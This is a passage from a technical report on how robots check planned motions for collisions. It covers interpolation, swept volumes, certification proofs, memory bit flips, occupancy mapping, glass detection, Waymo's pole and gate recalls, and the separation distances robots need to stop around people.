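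In the rod example, the clearances add up to 10 mm and the tip travels 40 mm, so the rule does not approve the motion. The checker then tests the pose halfway between the two, finds that the tip collides with the rod, and rejects the motion. If the clearances had been 25 and 30 mm, their sum of 55 mm would have exceeded the tip's travel, and the checker would have approved the motion with no further tests. The rule also does not approve the motion in the example of the two-joint arm and the post from the start of the report, because the clearances at the two ends were 0.2 and about 0.19 but the tip travelled 0.86.

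If the halfway pose is free and the sums are still too small, the checker halves the pieces again. The closer the arm is to obstacles, the more poses the checker has to test. When the tip slides along a wall with a steady clearance of 3 mm, each piece has to be shorter than 6 mm, and repeated halving produces eight pieces of 5 mm and nine poses to test. With a clearance near zero, the halving would go on almost indefinitely. A practical checker therefore sets a minimum piece length and rejects the motion if the halving reaches it. This may reject a collision-free motion, but it doesn't risk missing a collision.

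Sundaralingam and colleagues found some evidence that the poses in between matter in practice. They transferred more than 70,000 frames of human movement to a model of a humanoid robot, then added frames in between to raise the rate from 30 to 120 per second. A method that enforced the limits only at the original frames satisfied them 89.5% of the time, against 96.6% for a method that also checked between frames. The limits included joint ranges and ground contact as well as self-collision, and the methods differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of the benefit of checking between frames. But the researchers attribute failures of the frame-by-frame method to collisions that appeared in the added frames. The method that checked between frames followed the human movement less accurately.

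### Swept volumes

Continuous checking tests the whole motion instead of selected poses. The rule about clearances is one way to do this. Another is to compute the swept volume, which is all the space the robot occupies during the motion. In the rod example, the tip sweeps an unbroken strip from 0 to 60 mm along its path, and the rod at 25 to 35 mm lies inside that strip. If the swept volume does not overlap any obstacle, the arm will not hit one during the motion.

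The swept volume of a turning arm has curved sides that are hard to compute, so software usually approximates it. The approximation must enclose the true volume, but a loose one causes false alarms in tight spaces. A swept volume also doesn't record when the robot was at each place. Timing doesn't matter for a fixed shelf, but two arms that pass through the same corner one after the other have overlapping swept volumes even though they never touch. For two moving arms, the checker has to compare where both arms are at each moment.

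The plan's safety then also depends on timing. If one arm falls behind schedule and the other doesn't, they may collide in that corner. *VAMP-MR* describes a scheduler that lets an arm into a shared region only after the other arm has passed a set point, so a delay slows the robots but doesn't cause a collision.

Every checking method must test the motion the robot will actually make. Planners often shorten or smooth a path after finding it, and each change produces a new motion that must also be checked. Sundaralingam and colleagues warn that reworking a plan to suit the motors can invalidate the original plan's safety guarantees.

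### A proof for the whole motion

*Certifying Bimanual RRT Motion Plans in a Second* (Amice, Werner and Tedrake, 2023) presents a method for proving that a planned motion is collision-free. The method may reject a collision-free motion, but it never approves one that collides in the model.

The proof uses the fact that two convex shapes are apart exactly when a flat plane fits between them. For a single pose, finding such a plane proves that the two shapes do not collide. During a motion, the plane may have to move with the shapes. Amice and colleagues write it as *a*(*t*)·*x* + *b*(*t*) = 0, where *t* runs from 0 at the start of the motion to 1 at the end. For every pair of shapes that could collide, the computer must find *a*(*t*) and *b*(*t*) that keep one shape on the positive side of the plane and the other on the negative side for every *t*.

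Testing every *t* is impossible, so the method rewrites the condition using polynomials. Joint angles normally appear in the condition as sines and cosines. The substitution τ = tan(θ/2) changes cos θ into (1 − τ²)/(1 + τ²) and sin θ into 2τ/(1 + τ²). If the plan specifies each τ as a polynomial in *t*, the condition for each corner of a box is that a polynomial *p*(*t*) is never negative between 0 and 1.

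To prove that, the computer looks for a way to write *p* that makes it obvious. For example, *p*(*t*) = 1 + *t* − *t*² is negative at *t* = 2, but it equals 1 + *t*(1 − *t*), and neither term is negative between 0 and 1. In general, a polynomial of even degree is non-negative on this interval exactly when it equals λ(*t*) + *t*(1 − *t*)ν(*t*), where λ and ν are sums of squares. A similar formula covers odd degrees. Standard optimisation software can search for λ and ν together with the moving plane, and a solution holds for every moment of the motion.

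The main test used two arms, with 12 joints in total, reaching into a shelf. A sampling-based planner built a tree of 105 short motions, called edges, and the method checked each one for collisions between 246 pairs of shapes. It certified 31 edges as collision-free. A search through 100,000 poses per edge found collisions on 72 of the others. The remaining two were neither certified nor found to collide, so they may be false alarms.

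The planner sampled 100 intermediate points to extend each edge. The description suggests that an edge could join the tree only if it was free of collisions at all of those points. If so, ordinary sampling missed collisions on more than two-thirds of the edges. The shelf was chosen as a hard case, so this share is not necessarily typical, but it shows that 100 samples can be too few when the arms work close to a surface.

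Certifying the final plan took 1.211 seconds of solver time on a laptop, and certifying the whole tree took 31.5 seconds. In a second test, a single arm followed two curved paths that differed by at most 20 mm. The method certified all 30 pieces of the safe path in 8.99 seconds. On the other path, it certified every piece except the two that touched the shelves. Amice and colleagues say the method is too slow to replace the ordinary checker inside a planner. It is sensible to plan with a fast checker and then certify the finished plan once before the arm moves.

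The proof assumes a known environment in which convex shapes describe the robot and every obstacle. MIT AeroAstro's *Method rapidly verifies that a robot will avoid collisions*, the university's own account, says the proof has "100 percent accuracy" if those models are accurate. The figure applies only to motions that the method approves, since it could neither prove nor refute two of the edges. The obstacles must also stay still. A person walking at one metre per second covers more than a metre in 1.2 seconds, so the method suits a fenced cell better than a shared floor.

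The robot must also follow the certified path, which is a straight line in τ but not in joint angles. Suppose one joint turns from 0 to 90 degrees while another turns from 0 to 20. Halfway along the certified path, the joints are at about 53.1 and 10.1 degrees. A controller that interpolated the angles directly would have the second joint at 11.8 degrees when the first reached 53.1. If the arm reaches 0.8 m beyond the second joint, this difference shifts the tip by about 24 mm, more than the difference between the safe and unsafe paths in the second test. Amice and colleagues consider the distortion minor over the limited joint range of many industrial arms, but in a tight space the controller must follow the certified path exactly.

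### What faster checkers add

Thomason and colleagues get part of their speed from the order in which they test poses. They spread the eight poses that share a processor instruction along the whole motion, because neighbouring poses tend to give the same result. If none collides, all eight move along by one step, and this repeats until they have covered the motion. This order saves time only on rejected motions, because a free motion has to pass at every tested pose. Graphics processors also test many poses at once, by running thousands of small calculations in parallel.

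| System | What the time covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Thomason and colleagues, desktop computer | Median plan, 7-joint arm | 0.04 ms |
| Thomason and colleagues, small 7-watt computer | Median plan, 7-joint arm | 0.29 ms |
| Thomason and colleagues, desktop computer | Median plan, two-armed robot with 14 joints | 2.3 ms |
| *VAMP-MR*, laptop | One motion check, four arms | 0.033 ms (FCL: 4.8 ms) |
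| cuRobo, graphics processor | 75th-percentile plan, 7-joint arm | 36 ms |
| cuRoboV2, graphics processor | The same, with torque limits | 48 ms |
| Amice and colleagues, laptop | Proof for a finished plan, 12 joints | 1,211 ms |

These times are for different tasks. The planner in the first row returns a path without timing, which other software must add, while cuRoboV2 returns a smooth motion that the motors can follow. In some planners, collision checking no longer takes most of the time. In a typical cuRoboV2 run of 42 milliseconds, checks against obstacles took 3.4 milliseconds and self-collision checks took 0.8. For a robot that relies on a camera, the useful figure is the time from the image to the finished plan. *Collision-Affording Point Trees* (2024), which checks motions directly against the points measured by a depth sensor, reports that total, including the time to build its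 data structure.

Engineers can use faster collision checking to improve safety. A checker a hundred times faster could test the arm from the rod example every 0.4 mm instead of every 40 mm in about the same time, and would miss no rod of any practical thickness. Engineers could also add more padding, because a faster planner can search longer for a way round, or replan more often, so that each plan uses more recent sensor data. Benchmarks usually hold the step size fixed to make the comparison fair, as Thomason and colleagues did, so the gain appears only as shorter planning times, not as fewer missed collisions.

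A fast checker is useful alongside a neural network that proposes motions. Liu and colleagues collected published results for several such planners. MπNet reached its goal in 99% of problems, but 14% of its paths collided. A later planner, trained to avoid collisions, still had a collision rate of 3.1%. Alpamayo-R1, a vision-language-action policy for driving (a network that turns camera images and instructions directly into motions), had a close-encounter rate of 9%. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that safety-critical robots will run a conventional collision check on the network's proposal before any command reaches the motors.

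This division of labour is sound because the check doesn't depend on how the network produced the path. However, they estimate that adding collision checks to MπNet lengthens its planning time by 76%, which is their argument for a dedicated circuit inside the graphics processor. The check can only reject a bad path, so the robot then has to find another or stop safely. If the obstacle model lacks an object in the robot's way, a path that hits that object will pass the check.

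### Bit flips in the checker's memory

Chips built for motion planning introduce another source of error. Many keep a library of short motions, with the swept volume of each stored as small cubes or boxes. When the sensors detect solid objects in the room, the chip discards the motions whose volumes overlap them. Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots*, studied what happens when radiation or a stray particle flips a bit in the memory that stores these volumes. This is called a soft error, and because it leaves no permanent damage, testing the chip before sale can't rule it out.

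Suppose a chip stores one side of a swept volume as running from cube 3 to cube 12, which is ten layers. In binary, 12 is 1100. If the first bit flips, the number becomes 0100, or 4, and the chip no longer checks eight of the ten layers. With cubes 20 mm wide, the arm could hit an obstacle anywhere in a stretch of 160 mm and the chip would still report the motion as free. If the last bit flips instead, the number becomes 13 and the volume grows by one layer, which at worst causes a false alarm.

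Because some bits matter much more than others, Shah and colleagues rank them by how much of the swept volume's surface a flip would expose to unnoticed obstacles. The ranking depends on the robot and the chip but not on the room, so it doesn't require simulating every arrangement of obstacles. Protecting the highest-ranked bits gave a failure rate 12.3 times lower on average than protecting the same amount of memory without regard to importance, and 4.2 times lower than protecting the bits that the chip reads most often. These figures come from injecting faults into models of four chip designs. The ranking assumes a simple distribution of obstacles, such as one in which they are equally likely everywhere.

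The acceptable failure rate comes from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-critical electronics. Its four safety integrity levels allow at most 10,000 dangerous failures per billion hours at the lowest level and 10 at the highest. The second level allows 1,000, the same limit as performance level d for the robot functions described earlier, and this limit applies to the whole electronic system. Shah and colleagues estimated that using error-correcting memory throughout would raise the cost of an example chip from about $60 to $70, while protecting only the important bits would cost about 90 cents for the second level and $3.70 for the third.

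At those prices there is little reason to leave the memory unprotected in a robot that works near people. But error correction only preserves what the software wrote, so if the stored volume describes the arm with a gripper that has since been replaced, the chip will keep the outdated shape.

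## Building the model of obstacles from maps and sensors

Robots build their obstacle models from existing maps and from their own sensors, mainly depth cameras and laser scanners. A depth camera measures a distance for each pixel. A laser scanner, or lidar, sends out pulses of light and times their reflections.

### From distance readings to occupied cells

The software first turns each reading into a point in space. Suppose a depth camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, and a pixel 150 columns to the right of centre gives a depth of 2 m. The surface is then 2 × 150/600 = 0.5 m to the right of the camera's axis. Placing that point in the room also requires data on how the camera is mounted on the robot and where the robot is. If the camera points 1 degree away from its assumed direction, the software misplaces a surface 3 m away by about 5 cm.

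These points show where surfaces are, but planning a path also requires knowing where there is nothing. An occupancy grid divides space into cells, usually small cubes, and records whether each one is occupied. *Online Mapping and Motion Planning under Uncertainty for Safe Navigation* (2020) sets out the usual rule that the line from the sensor to the surface is free, the end of the line is occupied, and the space behind it is hidden. With 5 cm cells, a 2 m reading straight along a row of cells is evidence that about 40 cells are free and one is occupied.

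Because readings are noisy, the software keeps a score for each cell. If *p* is the probability that the cell is occupied, the score is *L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* is 0.5. Each ray that ends in the cell adds a fixed amount to the score, and each ray that passes through subtracts another fixed amount. If a hit adds 0.85 and a pass subtracts 0.4, a cell whose score starts at zero has a *p* of 0.70 after one hit, 0.85 after two and 0.93 after three.

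Someone then has to decide how high *p* must be before the cell counts as an obstacle. The drone in *From Monocular SLAM to Autonomous Drone Exploration* (2016) used a threshold of 0.86, which would take three hits at these values. With a threshold of 0.5, a single hit would be enough, so the robot would react sooner to a real obstacle but would also react to a stray reading.

A cell's past readings also slow the model's response to a new object. If ten rays have passed through a cell, its score is −4, and it needs seven hits before its probability of being occupied exceeds 0.86. At ten scans per second, a new object there would be missing from the model for most of a second. OctoMap, a widely used mapping program, therefore limits how far a score can fall or rise. With a lower limit of −2, five hits would be enough.

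OctoMap saves memory by storing the cells in an octree, which divides a large cube into eight smaller ones and repeats this only where the contents differ. Each larger cube takes the highest occupancy of its eight parts, as *OMU* (2022) describes, so checking only the large cube can't miss an occupied cell inside it. According to *OHM* (2022), finding a cell in a tree takes longer as the map grows, while finding one in a plain grid takes a single step. *Parallel OctoMapping* (2026) therefore derives a plain grid from the octree for the planner to search.

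Some checkers use distance grids built from the same data. A single false obstacle reduces the recorded clearance of every cell closer to it than to any real obstacle, and a missing obstacle increases the recorded clearance of the cells around it.

### Unknown space

A cell that no ray has reached is unknown rather than free or occupied. *Volumetric Occupancy Detection* (2023) points out that a tree with only two states can't distinguish such cells from free ones. OctoMap solves this by recording the cells that rays have passed through. *UFOMap* (2020) also stores unknown space as its own state and marks each larger cube with the kinds of space it contains.

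Unknown cells are common even where nothing blocks the sensor's view. Two laser beams separated by 2 degrees are 35 cm apart at 10 m, so about six 5 cm cells between them get no reading. The sensor also can't see the region behind each visible object.

If the checker treats unknown cells as free, an arm that reaches behind a cereal box may knock over a glass that the camera never saw. If it treats them as blocked, the arm can't reach behind the box until a camera has viewed the space from another angle. Treating unknown cells as blocked can even stop a mobile robot from setting off, because a scanner on top of the robot can't see the floor beside the wheels, so the robot starts up surrounded by blocked cells. Engineers can mark that area as free, but they are then assuming that nobody has left an object there, such as a toolbox.

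In *Practical Motion Planning in Unknown and Unpredictable Environments*, Vatcha and Xiao treat each pixel of a depth image as an obstacle made up of the visible surface and everything behind it. The robot doesn't have to recognise any object or know its shape. If a motion passes the check, no object slower than an assumed top speed can hit the robot during that motion. In their experiments with a seven-joint arm, the assumed top speed was 1 cm per second. If no next motion has passed the check by the time the current one ends, the arm has to stop where it is, and something may hit it while it waits.

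A common compromise for mobile robots is to plan the long route as if unknown space were free, but treat it as blocked within the robot's stopping distance. As the robot approaches, its sensors fill in the missing cells. This works only if a cell is empty whenever a sensor's ray passes through it, which isn't true of cells that contain glass.

### An error budget for a doorway

Even an obstacle that the sensors detect may be a few centimetres from where the model places it. Engineers list the possible errors and combine them to decide how much padding the robot needs.

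Suppose a robot's map is a grid of 5 cm cubes, and the checker treats each occupied cube as a point at its centre. The obstacle's real surface may be as far from that point as the cube's corner, which is half the diagonal, or 5 × √3/2 ≈ 4.3 cm. The camera's calibration may be wrong by up to 1 cm and the robot's estimate of its own position by up to 3 cm, and the robot may stray up to 2 cm from the planned path. If all four errors reach their limits in the same direction, they add up to 10.3 cm.

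With that much padding on each side, the robot needs a gap of 0.906 m. If a door is 0.90 m wide and the nearest occupied cell centres on the two sides are also 0.90 m apart, the checker rejects every path through it. This is probably a false alarm, because a robot in the middle of the doorway would have 10 cm to spare on each side and would touch the frame only if nearly every error were at its worst at once.

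Engineers often assume instead that the errors are independent, so that they partly cancel. They then add the squares and take the square root:

√(4.3² + 1² + 3² + 2²) ≈ 5.7 cm.

The robot now needs only 0.81 m and can pass. But the error can exceed 5.7 cm. If each of the four errors exceeds its figure one time in twenty, then under the usual statistical assumptions the total error also exceeds 5.7 cm about one time in twenty. A planner looking for a short path may also cut the corner and pass 5.7 cm from one side of the frame instead of keeping to the middle. If all the errors then reduce that gap, the robot hits the frame.

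The assumption that the errors are independent also needs checking. A camera knocked out of line by 1 cm stays that way all day, so the error doesn't average out from one door to the next. A robot that misjudges its position may also steer badly as a result. Many robots track moving hazards with a filter, and the error budget has to include the uncertainty of the predicted positions too.

Smaller cells are another way through the door, and they keep the worst-case bound:

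| Cell size | Padding, errors added | Gap needed | Padding, errors independent | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 10.3 cm | 0.91 m | 5.7 cm | 0.81 m |
| 2 cm | 7.7 cm | 0.85 m | 4.1 cm | 0.78 m |

Smaller cells need more memory and computing time, since a room has nearly 16 times as many 2 cm cells as 5 cm cells. They would reduce false alarms without allowing more missed collisions, as would better calibration or a more accurate positioning system. Switching to the independent sum would also reduce false alarms, but it would allow more missed collisions.

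### Glass

No realistic amount of padding helps with an obstacle that the sensors don't detect. *TOPGN* (Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 90% of the light that falls on a transparent object passes through it. A laser pulse may therefore pass through a glass door and reflect from the wall behind it. The mapping software then marks the cells in the doorway as free because the pulse passed through them. A rule that treats unknown space as blocked gives no protection here, because the map shows the doorway as free.

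Weerakoon and colleagues tested a small wheeled robot in five places with glass, clear plastic or mirrors, with ten runs in each. A planner that relied on a flat laser scan reached its goal in 2 of the 50 runs. Two methods that used camera images to detect glass succeeded in 10 and 8. Their failures included collisions, but in most trials the software misclassified open space as glass and the robot froze. At one entrance with an open door beside a closed one, the software classified the open door as closed and the robot never went in.

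The paper's own method succeeded in 41 of the 50 runs. Glass reflects a laser pulse strongly only where the beam meets it head-on, so the scan shows a bright patch at the height of the scanner and almost nothing above or below. The method uses this patch to locate the glass, draws a short wall across it in the obstacle model, and keeps the robot away from that wall. The paper includes a proof that a path that avoids these walls also avoids every smooth transparent obstacle in range. But in the trials the robot still collided in a narrow passage and near a strongly curved sheet, so the success rates are a better guide than the proof. In another scene, the scanner detected the glass only because it was dusty, so polishing a door can remove it from the obstacle model.

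*GlassGuard* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets two separate requirements for a glass map. Every cell that contains glass must be marked occupied ("no miss"), and every empty cell must stay free ("no spill"). The system finds glass in the camera image, uses the lidar to locate the frame around it, and rejects a proposed pane if its direction disagrees with the edges in the image. The check is stricter for long panes because the same angular error moves their ends further. If one end of a 4 m pane is placed correctly but its direction is wrong by 10 degrees, the other end is about 0.7 m out of place.

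They drove a robot for 2.1 km through nine scenes and compared the resulting maps with glass that people had marked by hand:

| Method | Glass detected at any time | Glass within 2 m that is in the current map | False cells at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlassGuard, panoramic camera | 85% | 89% | 15 |
| GlassGuard, ordinary camera | 82% | 84% | 17 |
| MonoGlass3D | 61% | 98% | 290 |
| GlassRecon | 44% | 83% | 85 |

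MonoGlass3D has the most complete map of nearby glass and by far the most false obstacles, partly because the evaluation never removed its old detections. A map that marked every cell as occupied would score 100% in both columns for glass, but the robot couldn't move. One component of GlassGuard involves the same trade-off between coverage and false obstacles. It deletes panes that no longer match the image from a new viewpoint. In tests on four scenes, it reduced the number of false cells entering the map by 10%, but it also lowered the coverage of glass within 2 m from 97% to 92%.

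These percentages are for cells 1 m wide, so a pane can be mapped well out of place and still count as detected. With 0.5 m cells, the best detection figure falls from 85% to 80%. Even with 1 m cells, about a tenth of the glass within 2 m of the robot is missing from the map at a typical moment. Guo and colleagues did not measure collisions, so it is unknown how often a robot using the system would hit glass.

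A failure to detect glass may have caused two collisions between delivery robots and bus shelters in Chicago in March 2026. A Serve Robotics robot drove through the glass side of one shelter, as CBS News reported in *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*, and within days a Coco Robotics robot broke another. Nobody was hurt. Coco said that its robots had never before hit such a structure in more than a million miles of deliveries. Popular Science's *Delivery robots keep crashing into bus shelters* describes the Serve robot driving almost halfway past the shelter before suddenly veering into it, so an error in steering or in the robot's estimate of its position could equally have caused that crash. Neither company had explained the cause.

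### Thin, low and overhanging objects

A sensor may miss a thin object because the object covers too little of its view. If a camera has 640 columns of pixels across a 90-degree view, each column covers 1.25 cm at a distance of 4 m, so a pole 1 cm thick doesn't fill one column. Polished metal makes this worse because it reflects most of the light away from the sensor. The grill leg that the park robot missed in its trials was one such thin object.

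The occupancy grid can also erase a thin object that the sensor has detected. Suppose a chain fills a fifth of a cell as seen from the scanner. One ray in five hits it and adds 0.85 to the cell's score, while the other four pass through and subtract 0.4 each. The score falls by 0.75 for every five rays, and the map soon shows the cell as free. Some mapping software prevents this by counting the cell as hit if any ray in the same scan ends there, but stray readings then create more false obstacles.

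Many mobile robots have a scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane. A scanner 20 cm above the floor misses the fork of a pallet truck at 5 cm and detects only the legs of a table. A flat map then shows the space between the legs as free, although a robot 1.2 m tall would hit the table top. A three-dimensional grid would at least leave the cells at table height unknown. Designers can add a camera that looks down or up, but it detects only obstacles within its view.

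### The utility pole in Phoenix

A robot can also detect an object and then ignore it. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo driverless taxi was driving through an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, on its way to a passenger. Wooden poles lined both sides of the alley, level with the road instead of behind a kerb, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles (Wessling, 2024, *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole*). As the car pulled over, it hit one of the poles at 8 miles per hour. Nobody was hurt, and the car had some damage.

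Waymo recalled the software and map in all 672 of its driverless cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the surface the car could drive on.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
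- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The filing doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. Since the software gave the pole a score, it must have detected something there. More sensors or finer cells would not necessarily have helped, because the software had data on the pole but left it off the list of things to avoid.

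The first two conditions also show how one safeguard can hide a weakness in another. On a street with kerbs, the mapped edge keeps the car away from the poles whatever score they get, so thousands of miles of driving there would give little sign that the score was wrong. The alley had no mapped edge, so the car depended on the score alone. Given the last condition, a rubbish bin beside the pole might have prevented the crash.

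Waymo began to analyse the crash the next day and changed both safeguards. It installed new software between 29 May and 3 June to improve the response to poles and similar permanent objects. By 6 June every car was also using a map with hard edges added near such objects. The map correction protects only places mapped to the same standard. According to Wessling, Waymo added 90 square miles to its Phoenix service area in the same month, so there were many more streets and alleys to map correctly.

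### Gates and chains

NHTSA was already investigating Waymo when the car hit the pole. The agency's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), which opened the case on 13 May, lists 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. The following month, NHTSA wrote to Waymo in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

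A second recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) states that NHTSA had asked about seven collisions with gates or chains between December 2022 and April 2024, and that Waymo told it of nine more between February and December 2024. None of the 16 caused an injury. Waymo attributes them to the way its system detected the object or the way it responded to the detection. It doesn't give a number for each cause, so readers can't tell how many of these barriers the cars failed to detect and how many they detected but discounted.

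Waymo's engineers had identified the problem before the investigation began. The company released new software in November 2024 and had installed it in every car by 26 December. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions but gives no figure. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing the two recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

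A gate is also difficult because it moves. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* for a collision in Los Angeles in December 2024 describes a car that had stopped at a closed gate arm. The arm rose for another vehicle, and after that vehicle had gone through, the Waymo car tried to proceed and collided with the arm. Waymo reported a similar collision in Atlanta in April 2025, at 5 miles per hour, after the whole fleet had the new software. This one case shows that the software had not eliminated the problem, though it doesn't show how well the remedy works overall. A model that records only the arm's current position will show an open lane even when the arm is about to come down.

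### Why a robot has to discount some objects

A robot that avoids everything its sensors detect can be unsafe or unable to do its job. Lidar picks up steam from manholes, exhaust fumes, heavy rain and drifting plastic bags. A car that treated these as solid would brake hard for a bag, and the driver behind might run into it. A litter-picking robot that treated grass as an obstacle could not move across it.

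As a simple rule, the robot should brake when *pH* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the probability that the object is solid, *H* is the harm of hitting it if it is, and *B* is the harm of braking for nothing. On a fast road with a lorry close behind, *H* might be 50 times *B*, so a car should brake if there is more than a 2% chance that the object is solid. In an empty alley at 8 miles per hour, braking for nothing delays the car by only a few seconds. If *H* is 1,000 times *B* there, the car should brake if the chance is more than 0.1%. A threshold that suits the fast road would therefore be too high for the alley.

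The rule depends on accurate estimates of *p* and *H*, both of which come from perception software. If the software classifies a pole as harmless with high confidence, the car will drive into it. In the cautious design for a home robot that follows instructions, the software that interprets the scene could add restrictions but never remove them. A damage score does remove restrictions, and a driverless car must sometimes allow this in order to drive through steam.

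Designers can limit the danger by requiring physical evidence before the software discounts an object, such as laser pulses that pass through it and return from the road beyond. The software would then discount a cloud of steam but keep a wooden pole in the model. It could also wrongly discount a chain across a driveway, because most of the pulses aimed at the chain pass through its gaps.

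## Stopping in time around moving people

A robot moving at 1 m/s takes four seconds to cross a 4 m hall. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 6.4 m in that time, so someone who was well clear of the path when the robot planned it may be standing on it when the robot arrives. A collision check can therefore be wrong even if the obstacle model had every object in the right place. A robot near people has to allow for where they may go and keep enough distance to stop.

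### Inevitable collision states

A collision can become unavoidable before the robot touches anything. *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) explains this with a robot moving along a straight line. If its speed is *v* and its maximum deceleration is *a*, it needs *v*/*a* seconds and *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At 1 m/s, with a deceleration of 2 m/s², that is 0.5 seconds and 0.25 m. If the robot is 0.2 m from a wall at that speed, an ordinary collision checker reports its configuration as free, but no command to the motors can prevent the crash.

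Fraichard calls this an inevitable collision state: a state from which the robot eventually collides, whatever sequence of commands it carries out. A state is safe if at least one sequence of commands never leads to a collision.

A person who walks towards the robot at speed *w* and doesn't give way makes the requirement stricter. The robot has to stop and then back away until it is retreating as fast as the person is approaching. Fraichard shows that this takes a distance of (*v* + *w*)²/2*a*, which expands to

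*v*²/2*a* + *vw*/*a* + *w*²/2*a*.

The robot covers the first distance while braking, and the person covers the second in the same time. The third is the distance the person gains on the robot while the robot accelerates in reverse to the person's speed. With *w* at 1.6 m/s, the three distances are 0.25, 0.80 and 0.64 m, for a total of 1.69 m.

From examples like these, Fraichard derives three requirements. When deciding where to move, a robot should account for its own dynamics, consider how the objects around it will move, and look ahead without a time limit. A robot that doesn't look far enough ahead can miss a collision. If the person in the example is 1.5 m away, a collision is already inevitable and will happen within 0.86 seconds. A robot that looks only half a second ahead calculates that, with full braking, a gap of 0.45 m would remain at the end of that time, so it accepts the state.

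Fraichard then applied these requirements to robots that had worked among the public. Three museum guides, Rhino, Minerva and Robox, allowed for their own braking but treated every moving visitor as stationary. An automated wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm's central station did predict people's motion, but it ignored collisions beyond a certain time in the future. All these machines had run in crowds for long periods without noticeable collision problems. Fraichard attributes this to people avoiding the robots, and he suggests that collisions could have happened if the visitors had been blind. He had no data to test this conjecture. If it is right, a good record among alert adults is weak evidence of how the same robot will do among toddlers or people looking at their phones.

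Testing exactly whether a robot is in an inevitable collision state is infeasible, because the software would have to consider every possible plan of unlimited length. Bekris's *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States* reviews the approximations. In a cautious one, the software checks only a few emergency manoeuvres, such as braking as hard as possible or matching the speed and direction of a moving obstacle. It treats the state as safe if at least one of them avoids collisions forever and rejects it otherwise, even though an untried swerve might have worked. Among fixed obstacles, the software needs to check only braking, since nothing will hit the robot once it has stopped.

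Moving obstacles are harder, partly because the software can't consider them one at a time. A robot in a corridor can back away from one trolley, but not from two approaching from opposite sides. Bekris describes a fast method that treats obstacles separately and so may classify an inevitable collision state as safe. More careful methods take longer to compute, which delays the use of new sensor data. They also require the obstacles' future paths, which nobody can supply for a person.

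### Passive safety

No robot can guarantee that nobody will walk into it, so Fraichard and others have worked with a weaker property called passive safety, which requires the robot to be at rest whenever a collision occurs. In the example of the approaching person, a passively safe robot needs only the first two distances, 1.05 m instead of 1.69 m, because it doesn't have to retreat. It also has to look only half a second ahead, to the end of its braking. These simplifications make passive safety practical to compute and prove, and researchers have produced a machine-checked proof of it for a mobile robot's controller.

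Passive safety still permits collisions with a stopped robot. A visitor can trip over a robot that has stopped behind them. A delivery robot that rolls onto a cycle path and stops 2 m in front of a cyclist also satisfies the definition, even though a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s who takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 8 m to stop. A stricter version, passive friendly safety, requires the robot to stop early enough for others to avoid it. But this brings back an assumption about people, in this case that the cyclist is watching the path and has working brakes.

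### The protective separation distance

ISO/TS 15066 applies the same reasoning to an arm that shares its space with workers. The arm's control system monitors the gap between arm and person and triggers a protective stop before the gap becomes smaller than the protective separation distance. Let *T*ᵣ be the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until braking starts, and *T*ₛ the time the arm then takes to stop. With the person's speed *v*ₕ and the arm's speed *v*ᵣ, the distance is

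*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*.

The first product is the distance the person walks while the arm reacts and stops, and the second is the distance the arm moves at full speed while it reacts. *B* is the braking distance, which is ½*v*ᵣ*T*ₛ if the arm slows at a steady rate. *C* allows for how far a hand can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it, and *Z* allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm.

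Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the arm moves at 1.0, and stopping takes 0.3 seconds:

| Part of the distance | 0.1 s reaction | 0.2 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the arm reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 0.80 m |
| Arm's travel while it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Arm's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Reach allowance | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Measurement errors | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
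| Total | 1.04 m | 1.30 m |

The person and the arm approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second, so doubling the reaction time adds 26 cm to the distance needed between them. The stop should therefore not have to wait for a planner. One in twenty MoveIt runs on the Fetch robot took longer than 3.1 seconds, and a delay of 3.1 seconds would add 8 m.

The total also depends on figures that are easy to get wrong. A reach allowance of 0.10 m suits a fine light curtain that detects a hand. For a scanner that watches a horizontal zone near the floor, the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such devices, requires at least 0.85 m because someone standing outside the zone can lean over it, which would raise the total to 1.79 m. The example also assumes that people approach at a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. With the original 0.10 m allowance, a child running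 at the arm at 3 metres per second would raise the total to 1.60 m, so an arm set up for 1.04 m could still be moving when the child reached it.

Slowing the arm considerably reduces the separation it needs. At 0.5 metres per second, with the same braking strength, it stops in 0.15 seconds and needs a separation of 0.64 metres. An installer can therefore set the arm to slow down as a worker approaches and stop only if the worker comes closer, which avoids many interruptions.

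### Where a person could go and where they probably will

The separation distance assumes that the person walks straight at the arm. A planner that moves a robot around people needs a fuller description of where they might be at each moment. One choice is the reachable set, which contains every position the person could occupy at a given time. If the only assumption is a top speed of 1.6 metres per second, this set is a disc around the person's starting point. Its radius is 0.64 m after 0.4 seconds, 1.6 m after one second and 4.8 m after three, plus the width of the body. As long as the assumed top speed and the measured starting position are right, the person can't be outside the disc.

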